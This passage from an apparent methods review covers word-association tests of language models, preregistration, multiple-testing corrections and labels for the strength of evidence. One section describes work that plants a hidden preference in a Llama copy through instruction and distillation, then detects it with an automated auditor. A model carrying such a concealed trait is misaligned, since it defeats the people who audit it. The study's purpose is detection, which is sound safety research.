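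That comparison can't count as a forecast, because it uses the moderation decisions to work out which topics matter. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment. They added a line before each of 5,000 harmless comments, stating that the comment came from a discussion of a particular topic, and compared the results with those for a neutral line.

| Topic in the added line | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
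|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | +0.26 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Democrats | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.18 |
| Republicans | +0.16 | +1.16 | +1.06 |

The figures are changes in the false-positive rate, in percentage points. Their direction fits the associations, since the imagined situations also leaned more towards Republicans than Democrats. But the effects are small, at most about 12 extra errors per 1,000 comments.

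The associations also did not predict which model would change most. GPT-4 Turbo had a stronger link between politics and wrongly flagged comments than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the political line affected it less. Three models are too few to settle this, and GPT-4 Turbo made fewer errors to begin with. The associations came from short descriptions of situations, so the study doesn't show whether one-word responses would predict moderation errors.

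### Male-coded responses to abstract cues

*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) reanalyses the LLM World of Words and tests whether abstract cues, such as *justice*, lead to more male-coded responses than concrete ones, such as *rock*. None of the cues had to mention men or women. Each response gets a gender score, which measures whether the word's embedding is closer to those of words such as *man* and *he* or to those of words such as *woman* and *she*. Guilbeault and Desikan calculated the scores with 12 embedding models.

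More concrete cues tended to produce less male-coded responses. The average correlation between a cue's concreteness and the gender score of its responses was −0.22 for Llama3, −0.18 for Haiku and −0.14 for Mistral, compared with −0.18 for people. These correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. They also depended on the scoring model. OpenAI's embeddings gave a correlation of −0.35 for Llama3, while one of the 12 scoring models gave small positive correlations for the language models.

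The link between abstract words and men also appeared outside free association. Across about 40,000 words and 63,000 phrases, more abstract terms had more male-coded embeddings, with an average correlation of −0.17. In Google Images, men made up a larger share of the faces for abstract words than for concrete ones, but the correlation weakened from −0.22 to −0.07 when Guilbeault and Desikan excluded words whose images contained no faces.

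This agreement is some evidence of convergent validity, but the measures aren't fully independent. The 12 embedding models that scored the responses already rate abstract words as more male. If abstract cues lead to more abstract responses than concrete cues do, those responses will be rated more male even if the language model has no gender bias of its own. Comparing equally concrete responses would help separate the two explanations. The results also don't show whether the gender scores predict other behaviour, such as whether the language model would assume that an unnamed philosopher is a man.

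### Planting an association and looking for it

In all these studies, nobody knows the model's true associations. Researchers can get around this by training a copy of a model to have a particular preference or association, then checking whether the test detects it.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Llama 3.2 3B a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. For the owl version, they instructed one copy to name the owl whenever someone asked for its favourite animal. They then trained a second copy, without that instruction, to match the first copy's word probabilities on unrelated text that never mentioned the preference. The second copy still picked it up. The researchers kept versions that showed the preference when the topic came up but almost never otherwise.

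Petri, an automated auditor, then questioned each model without being told what to look for. It found the owl preference in 37 per cent of 30 sessions and the Fanta preference in 33 per cent. Talaei and colleagues next used distillation, training a small add-on to make the original model imitate the altered one. The add-on was too small to copy every difference, so it mostly learned the most consistent one, the preference, and showed it more openly. Petri then found the owl preference in 70 per cent of sessions and the Fanta preference in all of them. Larger add-ons and full copies also learned the preferences, but Petri found the preferences in those models much less often.

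The study did not test word association, but it suggests that the usefulness of a cue list depends on its topic. In another version of the owl experiment, the model named owls in 94 per cent of its answers to questions about animal preferences, yet Petri detected the preference in only 20 per cent of sessions. A cue list about animals might have revealed it quickly because it would start with the right topic, but a list about energy would have missed it.

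In the energy study, the researcher could train one copy of an open model on news reports in which turbines fail and injure people, and another on equally long reports in which turbines work normally. If the test works, the first copy should give more danger words for *turbine* than the second, while their responses to *coal* should differ much less. Training several copies with different numbers of accident reports would show how strong an association has to be before the list detects it. The reports shouldn't look like association tests, or the model may just learn how to answer them.

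A planted association is only a partial stand-in for one that a model learned naturally. Talaei and colleagues found that the eight leading patterns of change in the model's probabilities contained 86 per cent of the owl preference but only 51 per cent of all the changes from training. A stereotype learned from millions of documents may be much more spread out and more closely connected with what else the model has learned. Talaei and colleagues expect such biases to be harder for their method, and leave demographic stereotypes and political framing to future work. The add-on also had an advantage because it works through the same part of the model as the instruction that created the preference.

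If a cue list detects a planted association, it can detect links of that kind and strength, but a high score from an unaltered model may have a different cause. Failing to detect a planted association is more informative if the model clearly shows it in other tasks, because the list has then missed something that affects the model's behaviour.

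## What to fix before a cue-list study and what to publish after it

Many of the results so far depended on the researchers' choices, such as the prompt, the temperature or the words used to represent a group. A researcher who tries several versions of a study and publishes only the one that worked can mislead readers even if every count is correct. The usual protection is preregistration, which means writing down the hypothesis, methods and analysis before collecting data and filing the plan with a registry that records the date.

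### Why cheap reruns make selective reporting easy

One run of the energy study needs only 2,000 one-word responses. A researcher with five reasonable prompts, four temperatures, three lists of danger words and two ways of treating refusals could produce 120 versions of the study. Even if the model treated nuclear and control cues alike, about six versions would be expected to show a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

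Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran a simulation to show how far apart such versions can be. It tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number that the person or model has just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) with three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers:

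9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications

Each specification produced an anchoring score, where 0 means no effect and a positive score means estimates moved towards the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' scores ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. They could even have picked three models from different families that all showed the effect and presented them as a robustness check.

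Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. The range also exaggerates how much two complete studies would differ, because each specification used a single question and most studies would average over several.

Psychologists took up preregistration after a similar problem with human participants. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies and found statistically significant results in 36 per cent of the repeats, compared with 97 per cent of the originals. Some economists have argued that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because the expense of recruiting people at least limits how many versions of an experiment a researcher can try.

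### What to fix in advance

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) sets out six stages: define the goal, validate the measure, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the data, and report the findings. The goal comes first because it determines what evidence the study needs. If a model only sorts responses into categories, the researcher has to show that it agrees with human coders. A claim about the model's own associations also needs evidence that the score is stable and relates to other measures as expected. A claim that the model works like human memory needs experiments on its internals as well.

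The table lists the choices to fix before the main run, with a possible entry for the energy study.

| Choice | Entry in the plan | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | A random draw from the nouns in a named glossary, with controls of similar frequency and concreteness | Choosing cues because they produce danger words |
| Response categories | A list of danger words from two coders who don't see the cues | Moving a word into the category because it helps the result |
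| Model | Exact version and dates of collection | Switching models after seeing the results, or mixing two versions without noticing |
| Prompt | Full text, including any system message and example | Rewording the request until a difference appears |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p, length limit and reasoning setting | Picking the settings that give the largest difference |
| Samples per cue | 50, each in a new conversation | Drawing more samples only for disappointing cues |
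| Refusals | A separate count for each cue, with no repeat requests | Retrying or dropping refusals according to which helps |
| Exclusions | Drop any cue with fewer than 25 valid responses, and its match | Removing inconvenient cues |
| Main comparison | Difference in danger share, with the cue as the unit of analysis | Testing many outcomes and presenting the best one as the original question |
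| Smallest effect of interest | 5 percentage points | Treating a tiny difference as important because it is significant |
| Stopping rule | 84 cues in each group, analysed once | Stopping as soon as the result is significant |

A random sample of cues is easier to defend than a list of words that seemed typical. Rodriguez and colleagues drew their cues at random from the Small World of Words and checked that people's responses were about as varied for the sample as for the full list.

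Human coders should see each response without its cue, because *waste* may look more dangerous after *uranium* than after *coal*. If a language model does the coding, its settings need the same care as those of the model under test. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) gave models 100 scientific reviews from 2020, presumably written by people, and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none as AI when given one review at a time, but 13 when given batches of ten. Lin recommends refining the coding prompt on one set of hand-coded responses and testing it on another, using the model that will code the main data.

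The report should give the prompt word for word. Lin cites a study in which models' moral judgements changed dramatically after trivial changes in format, such as replacing the label "Case 1" with "(A)". The report should also give the model's version and the date, because companies can update a model without changing its name. If settings are missing, other researchers may have to collect new data, as Rodriguez and colleagues did partly because the LLM World of Words did not report its temperature setting.

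The entry for refusals should specify whether they count in the denominator. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four preregistered studies of a language model and kept every question in the total, even when the program could not interpret the answer. A cue-list study that divides only by valid responses should plan to report the refusals for each cue, which a two-stage analysis also needs.

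The smallest effect of interest helps interpret null results as well as tiny differences. With a threshold of 5 points, an interval of 6 to 12 shows a difference large enough to matter, and an interval of 1 to 3 shows one that is probably real but too small to matter. An interval of −2 to 3 includes zero and rules out a difference of 5 points or more. The interval of −2 to 20 from the original 20 cues includes both zero and differences well above 5 points, so it can't show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

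The stopping rule matters because each extra test of the data adds another chance of a false positive. If a researcher tests the result after each fifth of the data and stops when it is significant, the false-positive rate rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. Lin suggests basing the rule on precision instead, for example by collecting data until the interval is narrow enough, whatever the estimate is. If cues vary as much as in the earlier example, a margin of plus or minus 5 points needs about 84 cues in each group. A glossary with only 40 usable words would give a margin of about 7 points, and the researcher should decide beforehand whether that is good enough.

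### Using a pilot list and then a fresh list

A researcher needs trial runs to check whether a prompt works, but trial runs on the final cues would spoil the test. In the energy study, the researcher could start with 104 nuclear words and a control for each, randomly assign 20 pairs to a pilot list, and save the other 84 for the final test. Close variants such as *reactor* and *reactors* should not be on different lists.

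The pilot shows how often the model gives a valid word, which odd responses the cleaning rules miss, and how much the cues vary. The researcher then registers the plan and runs the fresh list. The pilot responses stay out of the final estimate because they influenced the plan.

A fresh cue list protects against a result that depends on a few unusual pilot cues, but it protects much less against a prompt chosen for its result. Suppose only one of ten wordings produces more danger words for nuclear cues. If the researcher picks that wording, the difference will probably appear on the fresh list too, because the wording affects the new cues in the same way. The researcher should therefore choose the prompt by another criterion, such as the share of valid responses.

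Some decisions have to wait for the pilot. Vaccaro's template allows this if the plan states the rule beforehand, for example that the researcher will switch to a named backup prompt if more than 10 per cent of pilot responses are invalid. Researchers using the template also report how many prompts and models they tried, and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. Trying 15 prompts before registering one affects how much confidence readers should have in it, though it isn't misconduct.

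### Correcting for many cues or categories

The researcher may also want to compare nuclear and control cues on pollution, cost and health, or test which individual cues differ from their matches. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

Lin recommends naming a small family of main tests in advance and using the Holm procedure. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the family at or below 5 per cent.

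For a larger set of exploratory tests, Lin suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. In the usual method, the researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests. The researcher then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

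| Category | p-value | Holm limit | False-discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Pollution | 0.015 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| Cost | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| Health | 0.200 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In this invented example, danger and pollution pass the Holm procedure, while cost passes only the more lenient false discovery rate method. All three would have passed without a correction. The researcher might use Holm for these four categories and the false discovery rate for the 84 pairs of cues. If the exploration has no fixed list of tests, Lin advises reporting estimates and intervals without claiming significance. Either correction works only if the researcher counts every test, including those for categories left out of the published paper.

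### Running a planned set of specifications

Even a registered plan tests only one of many reasonable versions of a study. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of specifications and a rule for combining their results. In the energy study, five prompts at two temperatures would need ten rounds of data collection. The researcher could analyse each round with two lists of danger words and two rules for handling refusals, which makes 40 specifications. The combining rule might require a median difference above 5 points and a positive difference for every prompt.

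A specification curve plots all 40 estimates from smallest to largest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one, so a reader can see, for instance, that all the low estimates come from the same prompt. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reports all 960 combinations of choices in its reanalysis of an earlier study, grouped by machine-learning method and statistical test.

The 40 results aren't independent, because they all use the same cues and many reuse the same responses. A significant difference in 35 of them is therefore much weaker evidence than 35 independent results would be. To calculate an interval for the median, the researcher can resample the cue pairs with replacement, recalculate all 40 results and take their median, then repeat this a few thousand times.

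Thomas and colleagues object that researchers can choose robustness checks as freely as anything else, and that agreement among a few hand-picked versions does not show how large the error could be across the others. Listing the versions in advance and reporting every one addresses selective reporting, but the conclusion still applies only to the listed versions.

### What to publish

Other researchers should be able to recalculate the result and try different choices. For a cue-list study, that requires:

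- every cue, including pilot cues and any the researcher dropped, with its matched control and the rule that selected it
- every raw response before cleaning, with the exact prompt, model version, settings and time
- the counts for each cue, including how often each response occurred
- all refusals and other invalid answers, by cue and by model
- the code for collecting, cleaning and analysing the responses, and the coders' decisions
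- the pilot history, including abandoned prompts and models
- the registered plan and every deviation from it.

Figures for each model can reveal differences that an average hides. Schiekiera and colleagues could use 98.8 per cent of the free associations they collected overall, but the average number of different words per cue ranged from 14.4 for one model to 31.9 for another.

The pilot history is on the list because, Vaccaro argues, others can use published code to repeat the final version but can't see the earlier versions from it. Many machine learning researchers already publish their code, and some consider that enough protection.

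*What Does a Harness Repair?* had a rule that any recorded deviation from the plan would make every claim in the study "descriptive only", and applied it to its fourth study. Lin instead asks researchers to report both the planned and the revised analysis and explain the change. The first approach prevents researchers from excusing deviations, but even a brief network failure could downgrade a sound result. Lin's approach seems better for most cue-list studies, as long as the planned analysis appears first.

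Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) offer a more general checklist, *GUIDE-LLM*, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Researchers who use several models for different purposes complete the relevant sections separately for each model. A study in which one model answers the cues and another codes the answers would therefore need two sets of entries. Thomas and colleagues caution that checklists have had limited effect because they rely on researchers to report on themselves.

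Lin also says that conclusions should stay within what the study tested. In a worked example on whether models have a sense of self, Lin calls the measure "self-referential response consistency" and limits the conclusion to the test's prompts and conditions. The equivalent conclusion for the energy study would be that one version of a model, on certain dates and with certain prompts, gave more danger words to nuclear cues than to controls. The data would not support the much broader claim that the model fears nuclear power.

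### Objections to preregistration

A researcher can try many versions in private, then register the one that worked. Vaccaro accepts that a researcher can lie about the pilot history, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. A researcher could also register many plans and mention only one. To limit this, AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes plans public after a set period.

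As a stronger safeguard, Thomas and colleagues propose registering the study before the model exists. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Thomas and colleagues tested this with 20 models and 11 ways of setting up each of two tasks with no real effect to find. In one task, models classified reviews. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. When a set-up produced a false effect in one model, the effect failed to recur in the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

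The diary result is less impressive than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model that guessed at random would reach that threshold about 31 per cent of the time, so about 69 per cent of such effects would fail to recur, close to the 73 per cent they observed. Much of the benefit may therefore come from committing to one version and collecting new data, whether or not the model is new.

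Waiting to test a claim on the next model works well if the claim is about language models in general, or if the model only codes the responses. If the claim is about one model's associations, a new cue list is a better test, because a different result in the model's successor may only mean that the two models differ.

Vaccaro argues that researchers who preregister can still explore as much as they like, provided they label the results as exploratory. This is a reply to another objection, that preregistration may slow exploration and discourage researchers from following up surprises. The delay should also be short for a cue-list study, because the study is easy to rerun, which is also why selective reporting is easy. If a researcher notices that nuclear cues unexpectedly lead to words about secrecy, a registered test on new cues may take only a few days.

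The most serious objection is that preregistration can't fix a poor measure. A researcher could register a test of racial bias that uses the words *black* and *white*, follow the plan exactly, and still not know whether the result was about people or colours. In Lin's workflow, researchers must therefore validate the measure before the main experiment, and they can register the two steps separately. If the measure fails validation, they should redesign it or give it a narrower name. Lin acknowledges that this still depends on the researcher's judgement in writing the prompts, and that a measure validated on one version of a model may not work on the next.

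## How to label the evidence for each finding

A preregistered energy study might report one planned comparison of danger words, three comparisons that the researcher thought of after seeing the data, and a remark about how the model represents nuclear power. The preregistration covers only the planned comparison, but a reader who knows only that the study was preregistered may trust all five findings equally. Each finding therefore needs its own evidence status, a label for the kind of test it has passed, failed or not yet had.

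Findings from the same experiment can deserve different labels. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave language models descriptions of patients in pain and changed only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or suggested by a name. They call all their analyses exploratory because they did not preregister them. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient was significant after correction for the number of tests. For ratings of pain, they also showed that every difference was smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For strong painkillers, the smaller study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, so they report that they detected no difference but have not proved that there is none. Labeling the whole paper "no bias found" would hide the fact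 that the evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for painkillers.

### Schemes already in use

*What Does a Harness Repair?* labels each result as confirmatory, exploratory or descriptive. (A harness is everything around a model that affects its score, such as the prompts, the settings and the program that reads the answers.) The third of its four studies had 40 planned results, of which 20 were confirmatory, 10 descriptive and 10 exploratory. The exploratory ones all came from a set of forecasting questions that had 977 test items instead of the 1,000 the plan required. A conclusion that combines several results counts as confirmatory only if all of them do.

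A separate label shows whether a result was replicated. The researchers set aside two groups of items in advance and analysed both in the same way. A result is "replicated" if the verdict is the same for both groups, "not replicated" if the verdicts are opposite, and an "inconclusive replication" otherwise.

A small deviation from the plan made the whole fourth study descriptive. The researchers saved a digital fingerprint of every request during the replication run, although they had planned to log them all beforehand. None of the 8,426 numbers in the analysis changed, but five of 12 claims that had met their criteria lost that label. In the third study, "descriptive" had also covered results with a different limitation, such as a gain that earlier studies had already shown. Readers who see only "descriptive" can't tell whether the problem was a harmless record-keeping error or an unfair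 comparison.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, use fixed rules to decide whether an AI agent may report a finding about brain scans. The agent's analysis plan is final before any results exist, and a program then makes five checks:

- The result is still significant after correction for every test the agent tried.
- No measured difference between scanners or sites could explain it.
- The sample was large enough to detect a modest effect.
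- At least 60 per cent of reasonable alternative analyses agree.
- The effect appears again in independent data.

The researcher also chooses one of three standards in advance. Screen requires the first two checks, Replicate adds independent data, and Full requires all five checks. Only a claim that passes Full can be labelled "confirmed". A claim that fails Full is labelled with the first of "fragile", "under-powered" or "non-replicated" that applies, so a "fragile" claim may also have had too small a sample. If the agent then revises the analysis, the original claim keeps its label and the revised one gets its own, so the earlier failure stays on record even if the revised claim passes.

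*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers and gives each one of four labels. A claim is Supported if the evidence is sufficient and Unverified if there is too little to decide. If the system finds a problem, the claim is Flawed when no reasonable explanation could resolve it and Questioned when the authors might be able to answer it. Claims with equally strong evidence on both sides are also Questioned. The system splits a statement into several claims if its parts need different evidence. It may also rerun the authors' code, but the result counts only if the data, measure and model match those in the claim. Separating Flawed from Unverified is useful because it distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. However, none of the labels shows whether the authors chose their analysis before or after seeing the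 data.

Medicine has an older precedent, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Panels that write treatment guidelines use it to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome separately, so they may rate the evidence that a drug prevents strokes as high and the evidence about a rare side effect as low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel then lowers the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or likely publication bias, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

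Of GRADE's criteria, indirectness most closely matches a problem in cue-list studies. A model's one-word responses are only indirect evidence about its decisions, just as evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure is only indirect evidence that it prevents strokes. But GRADE rates a whole body of research, and most questions about a model's associations have only one or two studies to rate.

### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect

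CONFIRM and FactReview have no label for a difference that researchers have shown to be too small to matter. A cue-list study needs this label because "we found no difference" can mean either that any difference is tiny or that the study could not detect one.

In the original 40-cue energy study, for example, the interval runs from −2 to 20 points, so the data fit a difference of 18 points as well as they fit zero. If the true difference were 9 points, a study of this size would find no significant difference about six times in ten.

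An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large enough to matter, and looks for evidence against it. The researcher first sets a margin, here the 5 points from the study plan. One test then checks whether the data rule out a difference of 5 points or more, and another checks whether they rule out −5 points or less. If the result passes both, the difference is negligible by that standard. This is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. (The figure is 90 and not 95 because each of the two tests has its own 5 per cent error rate.)

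The 40-cue study could not have passed. Even if its estimate had been exactly zero, the 90 per cent interval would have run from about −9 to 9. With the 84 cues per group in the study plan, the estimate would have to fall within 0.8 points of zero, which would happen only about a quarter of the time even if there were no true difference at all. For an 80 per cent chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the number of cues in each group is

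(20² + 12²) × [(1.645 + 1.282) ÷ 5]² ≈ 187

Here 20 and 12 are the standard deviations of the two groups of cues, and 5 is the margin. The 1.645 sets the error rate of each test, and the 1.282 gives the 80 per cent chance of passing both.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a similar formula for comparing a model with a compressed version. The formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which would be right if the estimate had to clear only one limit. Because it has to clear both, a test sized with this formula has about a 60 per cent chance of passing, not the stated 80. A researcher would need nearly 40 per cent more test items to reach 80 per cent.

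Singh's main point still holds. None of the 16 published equivalence claims in Singh's audit came with a margin stated in advance, so readers had no standard to check them against.

A small average difference can also hide large differences on individual items. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths questions. Their scores differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but on nearly 18 per cent of the questions one version was right and the other wrong. Similarly, *radiation* could draw far more danger words than its control while *isotope* drew far fewer, and the average difference across the list could still be close to zero. An equivalence test on the average therefore doesn't show that the model treats the two cues in each pair alike.

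Many null results don't make up for a weak test. In the July 2026 version of the One-Word Census, Parikh tested 946 pairs of models for a tendency to share unusual answers. No pair showed a significant tendency after he allowed for how often each model avoids the most common answer and how unusual its alternatives tend to be. He warns that four answers in each of 31 categories are too few to detect weak links, so the result doesn't show that such links are absent.

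*What Does a Harness Repair?* handles this well. In one comparison, it compares a model's accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the same answer. It calls the model "above" or "below" that baseline if the whole interval is more than 5 points away, and "at" the baseline if the whole interval is within 5 points. Any other result is inconclusive.

### A proposed scheme for cue-list studies

We propose the scheme below, which uses parts of the schemes above. Nobody has yet tested it on published studies. It records four things separately so that a strong result on one can't hide a weakness in another.

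| What to record | Label | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| When the analysis was fixed | Confirmatory | A dated plan set the cues, prompt, settings, exclusions and comparison before anyone saw responses to the final cues |
| | Exploratory | The researcher chose or changed any of these later |
| Result | Negligible | The 90 per cent interval lies entirely within the margin |
| | Supported | The 95 per cent interval lies entirely on the predicted side of zero |
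| | Contradicted | The 95 per cent interval lies entirely on the other side of zero |
| | Inconclusive | None of these applies |
| Replication | None | Nobody has repeated the test |
| | Replicated | A separate run gives the same result label |
| | Not replicated | A separate run gives a conflicting label |
| | Unclear | The separate run is inconclusive |
| Kind of claim | Output | The evidence is response counts |
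| | Other behaviour | The evidence includes a different task, run in separate conversations |
| | Internal representation | The evidence includes hidden states |

The researcher should check for a negligible result first, because a difference can be clearly above zero and still too small to matter. The label "supported" refers only to the direction of the difference. The researcher can claim that the difference is also large enough to matter only if the whole 95 per cent interval lies above the margin.

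A deviation from the plan can change the labels of only the analyses it affects. If the researcher can still run the planned analysis as written, it stays confirmatory, and any revised version is exploratory. Under this rule, the late fingerprints in the fourth harness study would have needed a note but no change of label. The rule is more lenient than the study's own and depends more on the researcher's judgement.

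An inconclusive result can't be replicated, because it doesn't establish anything for a second run to repeat. For any other result, the replication label should name what was new, such as the cues, the prompt, the model or the research team. Parikh, for example, gave three GPT-5.6 models the same prompts again several weeks after the first test. Each model's favourite answer had changed in three to five of the 31 categories, and one model's favourite condiment had changed from mustard to ketchup. But their average surprisal had changed by no more than 0.16 bits. So the models' overall scores replicated at a later date, but some of their individual favourites did not.

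A replication can also repeat a mistake. The harness studies began with an improvement that had replicated on new items. The researchers then discovered that, in both runs, their program had sent the model the correct answer with every request. They planted known faults in the program to see whether a replication would expose them. In 9 of 20 cases, the replication reproduced the distortion, although in 7 of those 9 the design of the test largely fixed the size of the distortion. If two cue-list studies use the same code to clean responses, "replicated on new cues" doesn't rule out an error in that code.

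The kind of claim depends on the evidence, not on what the researcher wants to conclude. If a paper reports only response counts but also discusses what the model represents internally, the claim about internal representations needs its own entry, with "not tested" in place of a result.

### Labelling the 40-cue example

The first energy study had no registered plan, so its result is exploratory. The interval of −2 to 20 makes it inconclusive.

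Suppose the researcher then registers a plan and tests 84 new nuclear cues and their controls. The difference is 7 points, with an interval of 2 to 12. Later, another team draws 84 pairs from a different glossary, follows the same plan with the same model and prompt, and finds a difference of 6 points.

| Run | Difference and 95% interval, in points | Analysis | Result | Replication | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
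| Original 40 cues | 9 (−2 to 20) | Exploratory | Inconclusive | None | Output |
| 84 new pairs | 7 (2 to 12) | Confirmatory | Supported | None at first | Output |
| 84 further pairs, another team | 6 (1 to 11) | Confirmatory | Supported | Replicated on new cues by a new team | Output |

The second run was the first to provide clear evidence, so the finding was not yet replicated at that point. The original entry stays in the record unchanged. Both later intervals include differences below 5 points, so neither run shows that the difference is large enough to matter.

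| Stage | Honest sentence | Overstated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| After the original run | "In an exploratory comparison, the share of danger words was 9 points higher for nuclear cues than for controls (95% interval −2 to 20), so the result is inconclusive." | "The model associates nuclear power with danger." |
| After the original run | "The study was too small to show whether the difference is negligible." | "The model treats nuclear power like any other energy source." |
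| After all three runs | "In two preregistered runs with different cues, this version of the model gave more danger words to nuclear cues than to controls. Both runs used one prompt, and neither tested the model's advice or its hidden states." | "Replicated experiments show that the model believes nuclear power is dangerous." |

### How the census revised a finding

New data can make a label out of date. In the July 2026 version of the One-Word Census, which covered 44 models, Parikh reported that answers became more conventional with each generation in four of seven model families: Claude, GPT, Qwen and Grok. Average surprisal fell from 2.11 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.05 for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 1.88 to 1.26 over three versions of Grok. The trend did not hold in the Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek families, and the latest flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI reversed it. Parikh described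 it as a pattern in some families, not a general law.

In the October version, with 105 models, Parikh found no trend with release date across the whole panel after controlling for tier (whether a model is a company's flagship or one of its cheaper models). He also labels as exploratory the comparisons he chose after seeing the data.

Tier appears to matter in the July figures. OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models on the same day, and their scores ranged from 1.52 bits (Luna, the smallest) to 2.02 (Sol, the flagship). That gap is about as large as the drop from GPT-4o (1.84) to GPT-5 (1.32). A family can therefore seem to become more conventional only because the panel includes a flagship from one generation and a cheaper model from the next.

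Under the proposed scheme, the July finding would have been labeled exploratory from the start, because it rests on four families chosen after the results were in. The claim that newer models in general give more conventional answers should now be labeled inconclusive. Labeling the trend negligible would require an analysis that rules out any trend large enough to matter. The individual scores still describe the models Parikh tested, so the narrower statement that Claude Sonnet 5 gave more conventional answers than Claude 3 Haiku can stand. Each label should include a date and the study version, since anyone who read only the July paper would still cite the earlier claim.

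### Objections to labels

Any labeling scheme with cut-offs can give different labels to nearly identical evidence. For example, an interval of 0.1 to 10.1 points is "supported" and one of −0.1 to 9.9 is "inconclusive". The best remedy is to print the estimate and interval next to the label every time, including in the abstract, so readers can see how close the result was to the cut-off.

People may also disagree about which label applies. When two annotators labelled the same 500 claims for the FactReview study, their agreement was 0.757, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The FactReview system matched the reference label for 79 per cent of claims. Disagreement should be rarer for the result labels proposed here, because they follow from an interval and a margin. Deciding whether a deviation affected an analysis, or whether a task really tests a different behaviour,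 will still take judgement.

Researchers can also choose methods that favor the label they want. They can set the margin at 15 points to get a negligible result, or rerun the same code on very similar cues to get a replication. Reporting the margin and what changed doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers see the choice. A reader who thinks 15 points is too wide can compare the interval with a stricter margin.

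There is some evidence that rules fixed in advance help. Wei and colleagues built 150 claims with deliberate flaws, such as groups scanned at different sites. CONFIRM wrongly supported at most 3 per cent of them, compared with 23 to 38 per cent for the other methods they tested, including asking a language model to judge. However, the test favoured CONFIRM because it checks for most of those flaws. A researcher trying to get around the rules would look for a flaw they don't cover.

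In the same study, CONFIRM supported at most 61 per cent of the claims that the published literature backs, so its strictness led it to withhold support from many claims that are probably true. Rules like these would affect small studies most, because small studies are the least likely to have enough data or an independent replication.

Researchers can still publish under the proposed scheme, and an exploratory, inconclusive result with public counts can help someone plan a larger study. But if journals treat "inconclusive" as a failure, researchers with few cues will have a reason to omit such results or describe them more favourably. Findings on many narrow topics also can't be labelled "negligible", because those topics don't have 187 suitable nouns. A margin of 10 points would reduce the requirement to about 47 cues in each group, but the researcher would then have to argue that a difference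 of 9 points doesn't matter.
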